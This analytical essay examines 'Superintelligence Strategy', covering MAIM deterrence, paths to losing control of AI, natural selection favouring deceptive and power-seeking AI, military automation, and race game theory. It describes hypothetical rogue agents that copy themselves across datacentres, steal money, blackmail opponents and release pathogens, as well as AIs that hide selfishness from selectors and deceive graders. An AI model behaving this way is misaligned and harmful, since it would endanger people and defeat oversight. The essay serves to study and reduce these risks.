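# Military competition as a selection pressure on AI in "Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025)

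## The paper and the dangers it describes

*Superintelligence Strategy* is a March 2025 policy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang about how states should deal with one another as AI grows more powerful. They group AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology because it has civilian uses but could also kill on a vast scale, and they want governments to manage it with methods that worked for the other three. Their central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which any state that bids for sole dominance through AI can expect rivals to sabotage its project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which a first strike would bring a devastating reply.

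### The authors and their readers

In March 2025 Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety, as the Daily Caller News Foundation noted at the time. Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google. Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" for people in government. The paper came in a standard and an expert version, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* directed policy professionals to the expert one. The centre's advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described the paper as "a call to action" in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*. An opinion piece from the authors' side, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, presented the idea to the general public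 and urged the United States to warn that it would retaliate against destabilising AI projects abroad. The authors do not claim to be neutral between the powers, and one of their stated aims is to keep the West ahead.

Hendrycks explained the paper's timing in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He said that AI models that reason at length were improving fast and that China had closed much of its gap with the United States. He expected officials to start paying attention to AI quite suddenly, and wanted a strategy to be "lying around" when they did. He had been in Washington the week before, explaining the strategy to them.

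Wang left Scale AI for Meta in June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Having co-written a plan to deter reckless superintelligence projects, he now runs a superintelligence project himself as head of Meta's Superintelligence Labs. In November 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, Wang wrote that AI models would clearly become able to automate all AI research, and that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control if they improved themselves without constraint. He also rejected the view, which he found common in the industry, that superintelligence is inevitable.

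Schmidt has kept to geopolitics. He told a San Francisco conference in October 2026 that China's lag behind the United States in AI had shrunk from one or two years to about six months, and that the contest was not zero-sum, according to China Daily (*谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型*, 2026).

Hendrycks has shifted his emphasis towards the AI companies. In the 2025 interview he had called their behaviour "largely preset" by competition, and had told campaigners to press governments instead. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a cosmos full of blissful AIs. Two months later his centre led a public statement, signed by more than 1,000 people, on the risks that the AI company Anthropic was taking (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Both diagnoses may be right, but if ideology inside a company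 can also lead people to risk everyone's survival, then calming the rivalry between states would remove only some of the danger.

### States with nobody above them

"Superintelligence Strategy" defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks's examples in the interview ranged from weapons research to running a business. The authors avoid the more common "artificial general intelligence" because AI's abilities are so uneven. In 2024, models could solve complex physics problems and still miscount the letter r in "strawberry". The authors would rather have governments watch for three specific skills: sophisticated cyberattack, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research. Autonomous research matters most for relations between states because the authors expect it to lead to superintelligence.

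"Superintelligence Strategy" starts from a premise about states that doesn't depend on computers. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each must rely on its own strength. Since strength matters only in comparison with that of others, each must guard its relative power. Even if every state wants only to be safe, each will be alarmed when a rival grows quickly, a pattern that the political scientist Graham Allison calls the Thucydides Trap.

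This is the standard premise of the realist school in international relations, and Hendrycks and colleagues state it in a paragraph without defending it. Much of their argument depends on it. If states care about relative power, a rival's brilliant AI is a threat whatever the rival does with it, whereas states that cared only about how well off they were might welcome it as a source of cheap medicines. Schmidt's later remark that the contest is not zero-sum fits this premise badly, although he and his coauthors hope that shared growth will eventually make room for détente.

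On that footing they name three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control.

"Superintelligence Strategy" puts rival states first because AI may change what makes a state powerful. AI agents turn capital into labour, so a country's power could come to depend on how many advanced chips it owns, as it once depended on population. The military danger is worse, because AI might produce "superweapons". Some, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure in one attack, would let a state subdue its enemies while leaving nuclear deterrence in place. Others would destroy that deterrence: sensors that reveal submarines, systems that find every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. A state with these weapons could achieve a "strategic monopoly", complete and lasting military dominance over all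 others. The paper compares the position of that state's rivals to that of the Aztecs facing the Conquistadors.

"Superintelligence Strategy" lists these dangers as possibilities and does not estimate how likely they are. Hendrycks argued in the interview that a doubter has to bet on extra intelligence yielding no destabilising breakthrough at all, and he thought few governments would take that bet. This is a fair point about what governments will fear, but it is weaker as a prediction of what AI will deliver, since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang concede that a missile shield designed by a superintelligence would still have to wait for factories to build it.

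Terrorists are the simpler case. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that such a group could make a pathogen instead if it had AI to teach it. The paper also argues that attackers have the advantage in both biology and cyberattacks on infrastructure, because cures take time to develop and the software that runs power grids and water systems can go unpatched for years.

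"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness as responses to these dangers. Its form of deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and building safeguards into models the public can use. The paper does not propose guarding the weights against a superpower's spies, which it describes as implausible and even harmful to stability. Competitiveness includes making chips at home as well as in Taiwan, building drones, bringing AI into the armed forces and writing laws for AI agents.

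Nonproliferation has had mixed results since. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has backed the Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require location checks on AI chips, and cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. But Schmidt said in May 2026 that the limits on chip sales to China, which he had worked hard for, were beginning to fail. China had built top models on weaker hardware, and he disliked that it released them openly, beyond anyone's control, according to IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026). Those limits target a great power rather than terrorists, but a terrorist who can download a capable model doesn't need to smuggle the chips to train one.

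### Three ways to lose control

The remaining threat is loss of control, which means any process after which humans can no longer direct or stop the AI systems that matter. Hendrycks and colleagues think it could happen structurally, intentionally or by accident.

The structural route is erosion of control, in which people hand decisions to AI one sensible step at a time, each saving time or money, and control is lost without a coup. Companies that let AI guide their decisions outpace those that refuse, so the slower companies adopt it too. Business then moves too fast to follow without more AI. Managers lose the skills they would need to take charge again, and switching the systems off becomes about as practical as switching off the power grid. Armed forces face the same pressure with higher stakes, since a force that gave up its AI would be no match for one that kept it. This passage draws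 on Hendrycks's earlier theory that natural selection operates among AI systems.

The intentional route needs one person to release a capable AI agent without safeguards and tell it to survive and spread. An early attempt, ChaosGPT, achieved nothing. A far more capable successor might copy itself across datacentres, steal money as North Korea's hackers do, blackmail its opponents, or take over robots and use them to release pathogens.

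The accidental route to loss of control is an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AIs designs the next generation. If one AI could do world-class research at 100 times human pace, 10,000 copies of it would supply the labour of a million researchers. Ideas do not increase in proportion to labour, and "Superintelligence Strategy" assumes only a tenfold speedup overall, but even this would compress a decade of AI development into a year. People might be unable to follow what the AIs were doing or correct it, and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages. With today's safeguards, the paper considers loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people run a recursion at full speed.

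"Accident" is a slightly generous word for this, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that governments might see the danger clearly and still start a recursion, for fear that a rival will get there first. The governments would not intend the outcome, but they would knowingly risk it.

Military rivalry drives the structural and accidental routes. It has little to do with a lone person releasing an agent, since that could also happen in peacetime.

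### Which response answers which danger

"Superintelligence Strategy" pairs threats with responses late in the text. The first two columns below show these pairs, and the last adds the role of military rivalry.

| Threat | Response in Hendrycks and colleagues | Part played by military rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the basis of power | Competitiveness: making AI chips at home | Raises the stakes |
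| Destabilising superweapons | Deterrence: MAIM | Direct cause |
| Terrorism | Nonproliferation | Minor |
| Release of a dangerous AI agent | Nonproliferation | Minor |
| Erosion of control | Competitiveness: better forecasts and legal duties for AI | Direct cause |
| Loss of control over a recursion | Deterrence: MAIM | Direct cause |

MAIM therefore addresses two of the three dangers that military rivalry causes directly. A superweapon programme or a recursion has a datacentre, a staff and a power supply that a rival can find and disable. MAIM does not address erosion of control, which takes place in thousands of offices and headquarters at once, the rival's and one's own, and so presents no particular target to sabotage.

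To counter the erosion of human control, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes keeping AI systems under direct human authority. These systems should owe the people they serve the same duties that a professional adviser owes a client: loyalty, openness about what they are doing, and informed consent for important decisions. Forecasting systems should help those people see where a decision leads. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that automation will reduce human control over particular decisions, but hope to preserve it over the pivotal ones.

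These are sensible rules, but they do not reduce the competitive pressure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that people hand over decisions because those who hold back lose, and a duty to stop and obtain consent is a way of holding back. The rules also belong to the competitiveness part of the strategy, which urges armed forces to bring AI into command and control. The authors fear that human approval there may shrink to a reflexive clicking of "accept, accept, accept". Loyal AI with good foresight might also win more battles, in which case the safeguards would spread by themselves, but the authors do not argue for this.

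### The strategies the authors reject

"Superintelligence Strategy" presents its plan as an alternative to three others, including a hands-off strategy that would impose no testing on AI companies, sell chips to anyone who can pay and let developers keep publishing their models' weights. Supporters of the hands-off strategy believe that rules would let China win, and that widely available AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think it helps attackers more when it comes to pathogens and infrastructure, and if they are right, the strategy would arm terrorists.

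A voluntary moratorium would halt development, either at once or when tests reveal a hazardous skill such as hacking. "Superintelligence Strategy" objects that militaries want AI to have that skill. It also argues that nobody could verify compliance with a treaty, so each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on with its own.

The objection about verification has lost some of its force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that inspectors would check by tracking chips and limiting the computation used for training. They believe it would work technically if governments adopted it today, but admit that the political will does not exist. Some has since come from the industry itself. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for AI development to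 slow down (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. The point about militaries in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which was always the stronger of the two, still stands.

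The authors criticize the monopoly strategy most. Under it, one state would build superintelligence first and dominate the rest. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for AI. In the authors' scenario for such a project, the government gathers the chips and the best researchers in a desert compound, which satellites spot immediately. Many of America's best researchers are Chinese nationals, so many of the project's would be too. China would have no reason to wait quietly, since it loses if the project succeeds and may perish with everyone else if the Americans lose control of it. Hendrycks added in the interview with Frazier and colleagues that the plan had assumed a comfortable American lead, which was already vanishing. If Schmidt's figure of six months is right, the lead is smaller now. The authors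 diagram the project's possible outcomes and conclude that the typical one is extreme escalation, even where the Americans keep control of their recursion and get no superweapon out of it.

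## How military rivalry moves decisions from people to AI

People hand over their decisions to AI one sensible step at a time, so control erodes without the moment of government approval that a Manhattan Project for AI would need. Hendrycks and colleagues trace this erosion through four steps, most of which take place in offices.

### From drafting emails to defending the country

In the first three steps, companies adopt AI to keep up with their rivals, depend on it more as the pace of business increases, and become too entangled with it to switch it off. The AI systems first handle emails and paperwork, then run projects and departments, and eventually manage supply chains too large for any person to understand.

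In its account of how decisions move from people to AI, "Superintelligence Strategy" mentions the armed forces only at the last step, the cession of authority, and only in two sentences. The paragraph on that step then returns to business and ends by describing humans as marginal to their own economy.

"Superintelligence Strategy" is about national security, but its argument about erosion of control relies mainly on examples of companies. The military case deserves more space because it differs in two ways, which have opposing effects on the pressure to automate. First, a government can restrain companies. If the law makes every firm keep a human in charge of hiring, no firm loses ground to its domestic rivals by doing so. On the paper's premise that no authority stands above states, nobody can restrain them in this way, so military pressure is harder to relieve. Second, companies find out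 every quarter whether they are falling behind, while armed forces may go decades without fighting an equal. A general who automates in peacetime is therefore guessing about who would win. In one example from the paper, Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but it took the Second to show that Germany had overtaken it by using tanks more systematically.

Natural selection hardly appears in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper cites Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) beside a sentence about companies outpacing one another, and again in an appendix answer on AI rights. That answer warns that AIs with rights could soon outnumber people and that natural selection would favour the AIs. Neither passage explains the theory, so the argument has to come from the 2023 paper.

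### Why AI might evolve

Evolution by natural selection can occur without genes if three conditions hold: individuals differ (variation), later ones resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants spread faster than others (differential fitness). The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these conditions, and Hendrycks applies them to AI.

AI seems to meet all three conditions for natural selection easily. Many developers build different systems, and customers adapt them further, since an army and an advertising firm want different things. Developers make new models out of the code, data and designs of old ones, and they imitate whatever succeeds elsewhere. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft's browser Edge, which runs on the same technology as Chrome, the rival that drove out Internet Explorer. AI systems also differ in fitness, because people adopt, copy and imitate some far more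 than others. The amount of evolutionary change depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years, so AI could evolve very quickly.

Lewontin's conditions, however, are so easy to meet that meeting them proves little. Hendrycks lists musical genres, car designs and legal systems among the things that meet them, and people don't fear that any of these will take over. He answers that AI agents, unlike car designs, can act in the world, so it matters much more which traits spread among them. That is fair, but the conditions don't determine which traits will spread.

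### Selecting armies and selecting machines

Military rivalry could select for armed forces that automate, because they defeat those that don't or frighten them into automating too. It could also select for certain AI systems, because armed forces choose among those available and developers copy the ones chosen.

Selection of adopters is enough to erode human control. If every army that keeps humans in charge loses, humans will not stay in charge for long, no matter how obedient the AI is. Selection of systems adds a more pessimistic claim about the kind of AI that will replace them. Hendrycks makes both claims together. He expects governments to adopt the most effective agents they can get in order to beat their rivals, and he expects those agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral constraints.

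The simplest reason effective agents have such unpleasant traits is that constraints limit an agent's options. An agent ordered never to break the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught. The two behave alike most of the time, but occasionally an agent can gain from an undetected crime, and the less scrupulous one pulls ahead. A military example would be a drone that must wait for an operator's approval before it fires. Whenever the operator is slow or the enemy jams the link, it loses to a drone that doesn't have to wait.

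The way models are graded encourages deception. Developers reward a model for answers that people believe to be right, so a model can do well by telling people what they expect to hear. An army that judges its systems in exercises could make the same mistake and buy the ones that impress the umpires. Competition favors power-seeking because an agent with more resources and influence does its job better, which gives its owner a reason to keep it. A system deeply embedded in daily operations is also harder to switch off, and so more likely to stay in use.

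Hendrycks groups these traits under "selfishness", by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others. This definition is much broader than the everyday one. It does not require malice or even awareness, and it includes an AI that puts people out of work.

His evidence that competition already erodes safety comes from the history of AI research. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, could easily have beaten Deep Blue but is much harder to understand. Developers gave up transparency for performance, so competition did remove a safety property in this case. But nobody preferred AlphaZero for being opaque; its opacity came with its skill. For competition to favor deception and power-seeking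 in the same way, they would also have to come with greater skill, and the history of chess programs can't show that they will.

### The arithmetic of selection

Hendrycks rests the theory on the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a trait's frequency. When copies keep the trait unchanged, it reads:

change in share = Cov(w, z) / mean w

Let z be 1 for a military system that acts without human approval and 0 for one that waits. A system's fitness, w, is the number of copies of it in the next round for each copy in this one. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how much fitness and the trait z vary together.

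In an invented example, systems that act without human approval make up 20% of weapons and have a fitness (rate of spread) of 1.5 per round of purchases, against 1.0 for the rest. Mean fitness is then 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.1. For a yes-or-no trait, the covariance between the trait and fitness is the share with the trait, times the share without it, times the difference in fitness: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. Dividing 0.08 by the mean fitness of 1.1 gives a rise of about 7 percentage points, from 20% to 27%. After five rounds, about 65.5% of weapons act without approval, even though nobody decided that most of them should.

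A rule that made such systems more expensive to buy or use would slow their spread. The table compares a weak rule with a stronger one.

| Rate of spread without approval | Share at start | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (no rule) | 20% | 27.3% | 65.5% |
| 1.1 (weak rule) | 20% | 21.6% | 28.7% |
| 0.9 (stronger rule) | 20% | 18.4% | 12.9% |

The rule has to push the rate below that of the supervised systems, which it can do without banning anything. A weaker rule only slows the change.

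This calculation assumes that unsupervised systems spread at 1.5 and doesn't show that they do. The short form of the equation also leaves out a term for changes made during copying. For example, armies might buy the unsupervised drone because it is the best on the market, then add an approval step before using it. If enough armies do this, unsupervised systems can make up a smaller share of those in use even while their designs sell best. People can therefore affect the outcome both when armies buy a system and when they decide how to run it.

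### When seconds count

A fixed advantage of 1.5 may understate the military problem, because the advantage can grow. Hendrycks and colleagues describe battlefields where data arrive faster than officers can absorb them, which tempts commanders to rely on automated judgement. An army that does so leaves its enemy less time to respond. Waiting for human approval then puts the enemy at a greater disadvantage, so it automates too, and the first army has to speed up again. Each side might prefer a slower war but fall behind if it slowed down alone.

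The loop could end in a flash war, in which automated military systems escalate a conflict too fast for humans to stop it. The name comes from the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped erase about a trillion dollars in share value within minutes. Unlike the market losses, which were soon recovered, deaths in a flash war would be irreversible.

Human delay was useful in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and didn't report an attack. If the response had been automatic, the malfunction could have started a nuclear war. A single error could have the same result between two AI systems working as instructed, even if neither was selfish or shaped by generations of evolution.

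### Advice to automate

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes this danger but still advises states to automate. Its chapter on military strength recommends a secure supply of drones and the use of AI in both command and control and cyberattacks. It would require explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks, but suggests that such approval may matter less for each lower-level engagement.

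Leaving fast battlefield decisions to AI and slower strategic ones to people is sensible, within limits. An officer can't approve every shot at an incoming swarm of drones, but a decision to bomb a capital can usually wait for a phone call. A state whose nuclear-armed submarines would survive a first strike doesn't have to respond within minutes. Nuclear deterrence therefore protects human control over the most important decisions, though that protection may not last if someone builds sensors that can locate the submarines.

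A flash war starts with a minor mistake, and minor engagements are the ones that would go ahead without human approval. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that drones may approach disputed borders or misread ambiguous signals, and they suggest crisis hotlines and regular exchanges between rivals. But people on a hotline can respond only as fast as they can talk. Someone also has to recognise that the next attack would be escalatory in time to stop it, and in a fast enough exchange, software would have to do that too. The problem is worse in cyberattacks, because "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends AI hackers partly for their speed, and they would lose that advantage if they had to wait for approval.

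"Superintelligence Strategy" lists "meaningful human control" over AI-assisted command among its "wicked problems", which have no final fix and need constant adjustment. But its theory of how human control erodes gives armies a reason to adjust only towards less of it. A state that keeps its human backstop bears all the disadvantage of the delay but shares the benefit, a lower risk of accidental war, with its enemy.

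### Breeders and battlefields

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. Domestic dogs meet the conditions too, yet breeders have selected many of them for meekness and obedience, and have killed or refused to breed the ones that bit people. Evolution tends to produce selfish creatures when nobody chooses which ones reproduce, but people choose which AI systems to build, release and discard. Boudry and Friederich point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

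They argue that Hendrycks starts from a minimal definition of natural selection, which covers dog breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. AI development also differs from biological evolution because companies freely borrow ideas from one another and engineers make large, planned changes, while evolution mostly proceeds by small ones.

Competition alone doesn't change this. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where rival companies have made flying steadily safer because passengers want to survive, regulators impose standards and accidents ruin reputations. They make a similar case for nuclear power, despite early predictions that competition would weaken its safety standards.

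Boudry and Friederich make two concessions that matter for military AI. The first is that a "domesticated" AI can still be dangerous. An AI that the military has selected for killing efficiently is as domesticated as a fighting dog. The second is that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision could "go feral" and begin to evolve blindly. If those systems then competed for resources over many generations, Boudry and Friederich agree that the outcome could gravely endanger human societies. They borrow an extreme military example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army breeds the ultimate soldier by walling off a robot factory and letting millions of robots fight for control of it. The winners reproduce, so the fighting selects the robots even though the army set up the contest.

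Hendrycks had anticipated the breeder objection in an appendix, where he argues that the people nominally in control often have little choice because they must select whatever keeps them competitive. If someone breeds an AI for competitiveness, he is willing to call that natural selection. He adds that a careful developer may produce unselfish agents and lose to a careless one, and that once people depend on a system, it may be too late to breed the bad traits out. A capable agent might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that in this last argument Hendrycks assumes the selfishness he is trying to explain. In their view, the process would count as natural selection only if selfishness built up over many generations while the designers failed to counter it.

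The two sides' dispute over the definition of natural selection is partly about wording. Their substantive disagreement is about how much freedom the breeder has, which for military AI probably changes when war breaks out.

In peacetime, a military buyer selects AI much as a breeder selects animals. It writes specifications, runs trials and rejects what fails. Few customers care more about obedience, since a weapon that ignores its commander is useless at best. This is a strong reason to doubt that armies will knowingly buy power-seeking AI. But the military buyer lacks much of what made aviation safe. Weapons mostly endanger people who aren't their customers, and the government that would regulate the weapons also wants to win with them.

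In wartime, enemy action also affects which AI systems are selected. If units that wait for approval keep getting destroyed, the buyer will rewrite the specification to remove the approval step. The buyer is still a breeder in the philosophers' sense and can still select for obedience, so a commander may get a machine that follows orders perfectly but never stops to ask. People could therefore gradually lose control even if no AI is selfish. Hendrycks needs a further argument to show that machines would seek power for themselves.

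### What armed forces are doing

The United States is trying to automate faster. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The plan would put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

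Hegseth named the effort Project Agincourt because English longbows beat a larger French army at Agincourt in 1415. The name implies that military competition favors those who adopt new technology, though Vincent points out that France went on to win the Hundred Years' War.

The planned command is evidence that a leading power expects adopters to win, and that expectation is enough to drive adoption even before a war tests it. But the Pentagon thinks it needs a new headquarters to overcome the obstacles that have held adoption back, which suggests that the pressure is weaker than the theory implies. The command's mission to build cheap unmanned forces in large numbers is little evidence of how many decisions those forces will make without people, and no evidence that the Pentagon prefers systems with weaker constraints.

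Evidence that military competition selects among AI systems would appear in contracts, for instance if a military pressed a supplier to drop its usage limits and bought from a more permissive rival when the supplier refused. This would show selection only for weak constraints, since a buyer can want fewer restrictions without wanting an AI that deceives its owner.

International rules could change the incentives for everyone at once, much as the stronger rule does in the table. At UN talks that ended on November 21, 2026, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on autonomous weapons soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), and countries agreed to further talks to develop rules within two years, without deciding whether those rules would be binding. ABC News described the result as "no firm commitment"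 in the headline of *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

This outcome is not an example of either kind of selection, because no army lost for lack of autonomous weapons and no buyer chose one system over another. Big arms producers also have ordinary reasons to resist limits on what they make, besides any fear of falling behind. But the support of around 100 countries for binding rules is evidence against the pressure being universal. Many governments would accept a binding limit if it also bound their rivals, and the states that refused are among those whose weapons the others would have to match.

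## Why states might gamble on superintelligence, and how MAIM is meant to stop them

Armed forces hand over decisions to AI gradually, but a government would have to choose to start an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a government doing so to get a decade of AI progress in a year. If this produced a superintelligence, the state that controlled it might gain a strategic monopoly. Even if the recursion levelled off earlier, it could leave the state's rivals behind for years.

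### The safeguard that costs the most time

"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that anyone who attempts a recursion use layers of safeguards. Developers would train the AIs to be honest and to defer to people, cut them off from outside networks, and use other AIs to watch for deception. People would check the work as a last line of defence. The AIs would change with every generation, so the safeguards would have to change too.

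Human review slows a recursion because the AIs must wait for people to check their work. Suppose a person can check a piece of research in a tenth of the time a person would take to do it. One AI working at 100 times human pace would then keep ten reviewers busy, and the 10,000 copies in the example from "Superintelligence Strategy" would need 100,000. A project that couldn't find that many experts would have to slow down or leave most of the work unchecked.

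Hendrycks and colleagues say that competition could make all the safeguards a lower priority, since testing and control research also use computing power that could speed up development. But human review is the one they describe as limiting machines to human speed. A state in a race would therefore be tempted to drop it first, although the paper doesn't rank the safeguards this way. Without review, the project could drift away from what its commanders wanted, and if they lost control, they could not go back to a safer version.

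### Better dead than Red

A government might understand all this and still pursue superintelligence. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would reason the same way about AI and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of it rather than fall behind. If several powers did so, the result would be "global Russian roulette".

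"Superintelligence Strategy" contrasts this with the first atomic test. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how much risk was acceptable, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. The test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

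Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to stay near Compton's standard, but they place the episode after the defeat of Nazi Germany, when the Americans no longer had to fear a German bomb and had little to lose by being cautious. They had more to lose by it in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even, as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) recall in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.

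### What the gamble is worth

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also gives an example in which military leaders estimate that giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control over superhuman AIs, which could mean extinction. They put the chance of losing a war at 99% if they hold back. The authors argue that rational leaders may accept the 10% risk.

Whether states should gamble depends on how bad defeat is, which the example doesn't specify. Suppose, for illustration, that surviving undefeated is worth 1, defeat 0.5 and extinction 0, and that the gamble either succeeds or ends in extinction. Gambling then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, compared with 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.5, for refraining. But if two states reason this way and their risks are independent, the chance that both gambles end safely is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which leaves a 19% risk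 of extinction.

Gambling still scores higher for a state that knows its rival will gamble. The state faces the rival's 10% risk whatever it does, so both scores fall by a tenth, to 0.81 for gambling and about 0.45 for refraining.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) formally models a stronger version of this idea. In the model, a catastrophe ruins everyone, whichever side causes it, so its size doesn't affect each side's decision about when to deploy. A worse catastrophe therefore widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", where competitors deploy even though the expected result, counting the risk, is a loss, and it does not slow the race. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, relies on the prospect of a shared disaster making both sides hold back. Tan's result depends on treating the rival's acceleration as given, so that waiting protects nobody.

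The illustration also favors the gamble by placing extinction no further below defeat than defeat is below survival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) varies that distance in a model where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched enemies in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, the model's formulas imply that a state should match its rival's pause if the gap between defeat and catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times the gap between a safe win and defeat. If the ratio exceeds about 8.9, the state should pause even while its rival races. The illustration's ratio is 1, so both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they would prefer to pause together, but each has to trust the other to do it.

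### Whether the race is worth running

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing to build human-level AI is a mistake even for a selfish state. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma in which, whatever its rival does, each state does better by racing, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from that game and revise its payoffs in three steps.

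| Outcome for a state | Supporters' view | Higher risks | Doubtful dominance | Cooperation and deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Superintelligence Strategy" lowers the payoff of a mutual race because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war. Safety researchers have less time to study each generation of AI, and discovering that a system is dangerous does little to help a state that can't risk stopping. The paper lowers the payoff of racing alone because a small lead may not bring dominance, and a rival can steal the leader's models or sabotage its project. An intelligence explosion might produce a large lead, but it would also make human control of the result less likely.

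The numbers only rank the outcomes, but they show how much each step contributes. Higher risks alone don't end the dilemma, since racing still scores 4 against 3 if the rival holds back and 1 against 0 if it doesn't. Doubts about dominance only make racing and restraint tie if the rival holds back. Restraint becomes the better reply to restraint in the last step, when cooperation and deterrence raise the value of a world without a race. Game theorists call the result a stag hunt. Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it were certain its rival would race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that starts racing makes its rival more likely to race.

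The 10% gamble also becomes a stag hunt if both states can refrain. If both do, neither faces defeat and each scores 1, compared with 0.9 for gambling alone. But this assumes that states want only to be safe. A state that valued dominance at 1.2 would score 1.08 by gambling alone, so it would gamble.

In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race had begun. Governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open to download. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still find no clear sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public. They add that the US has loosened its limits on chip sales to China, which would be odd during a race. They worry that American talk of a race could push China into one.

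### How the threat of sabotage changes the sum

MAIM is supposed to make restraint safe, because a state that can disable its rival's project no longer has to expect defeat if it refrains. With the same values as before, refraining scores 1 minus half the chance of defeat, which beats the 0.9 for gambling only if the chance of defeat is below 20%. If the rival's project would otherwise bring certain victory, sabotage or the threat of it has to stop the project more than 80% of the time. If defeat were as bad as extinction, it would have to stop the project more than 90% of the time.

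This illustrative calculation is not from "Superintelligence Strategy". It suggests that even an imperfect MAIM could discourage a 10% gamble, but that MAIM could not make states anywhere near as cautious as Compton. A state with these values would reject a three-in-a-million risk only if its chance of defeat were below six in a million, and no deterrent is that reliable.

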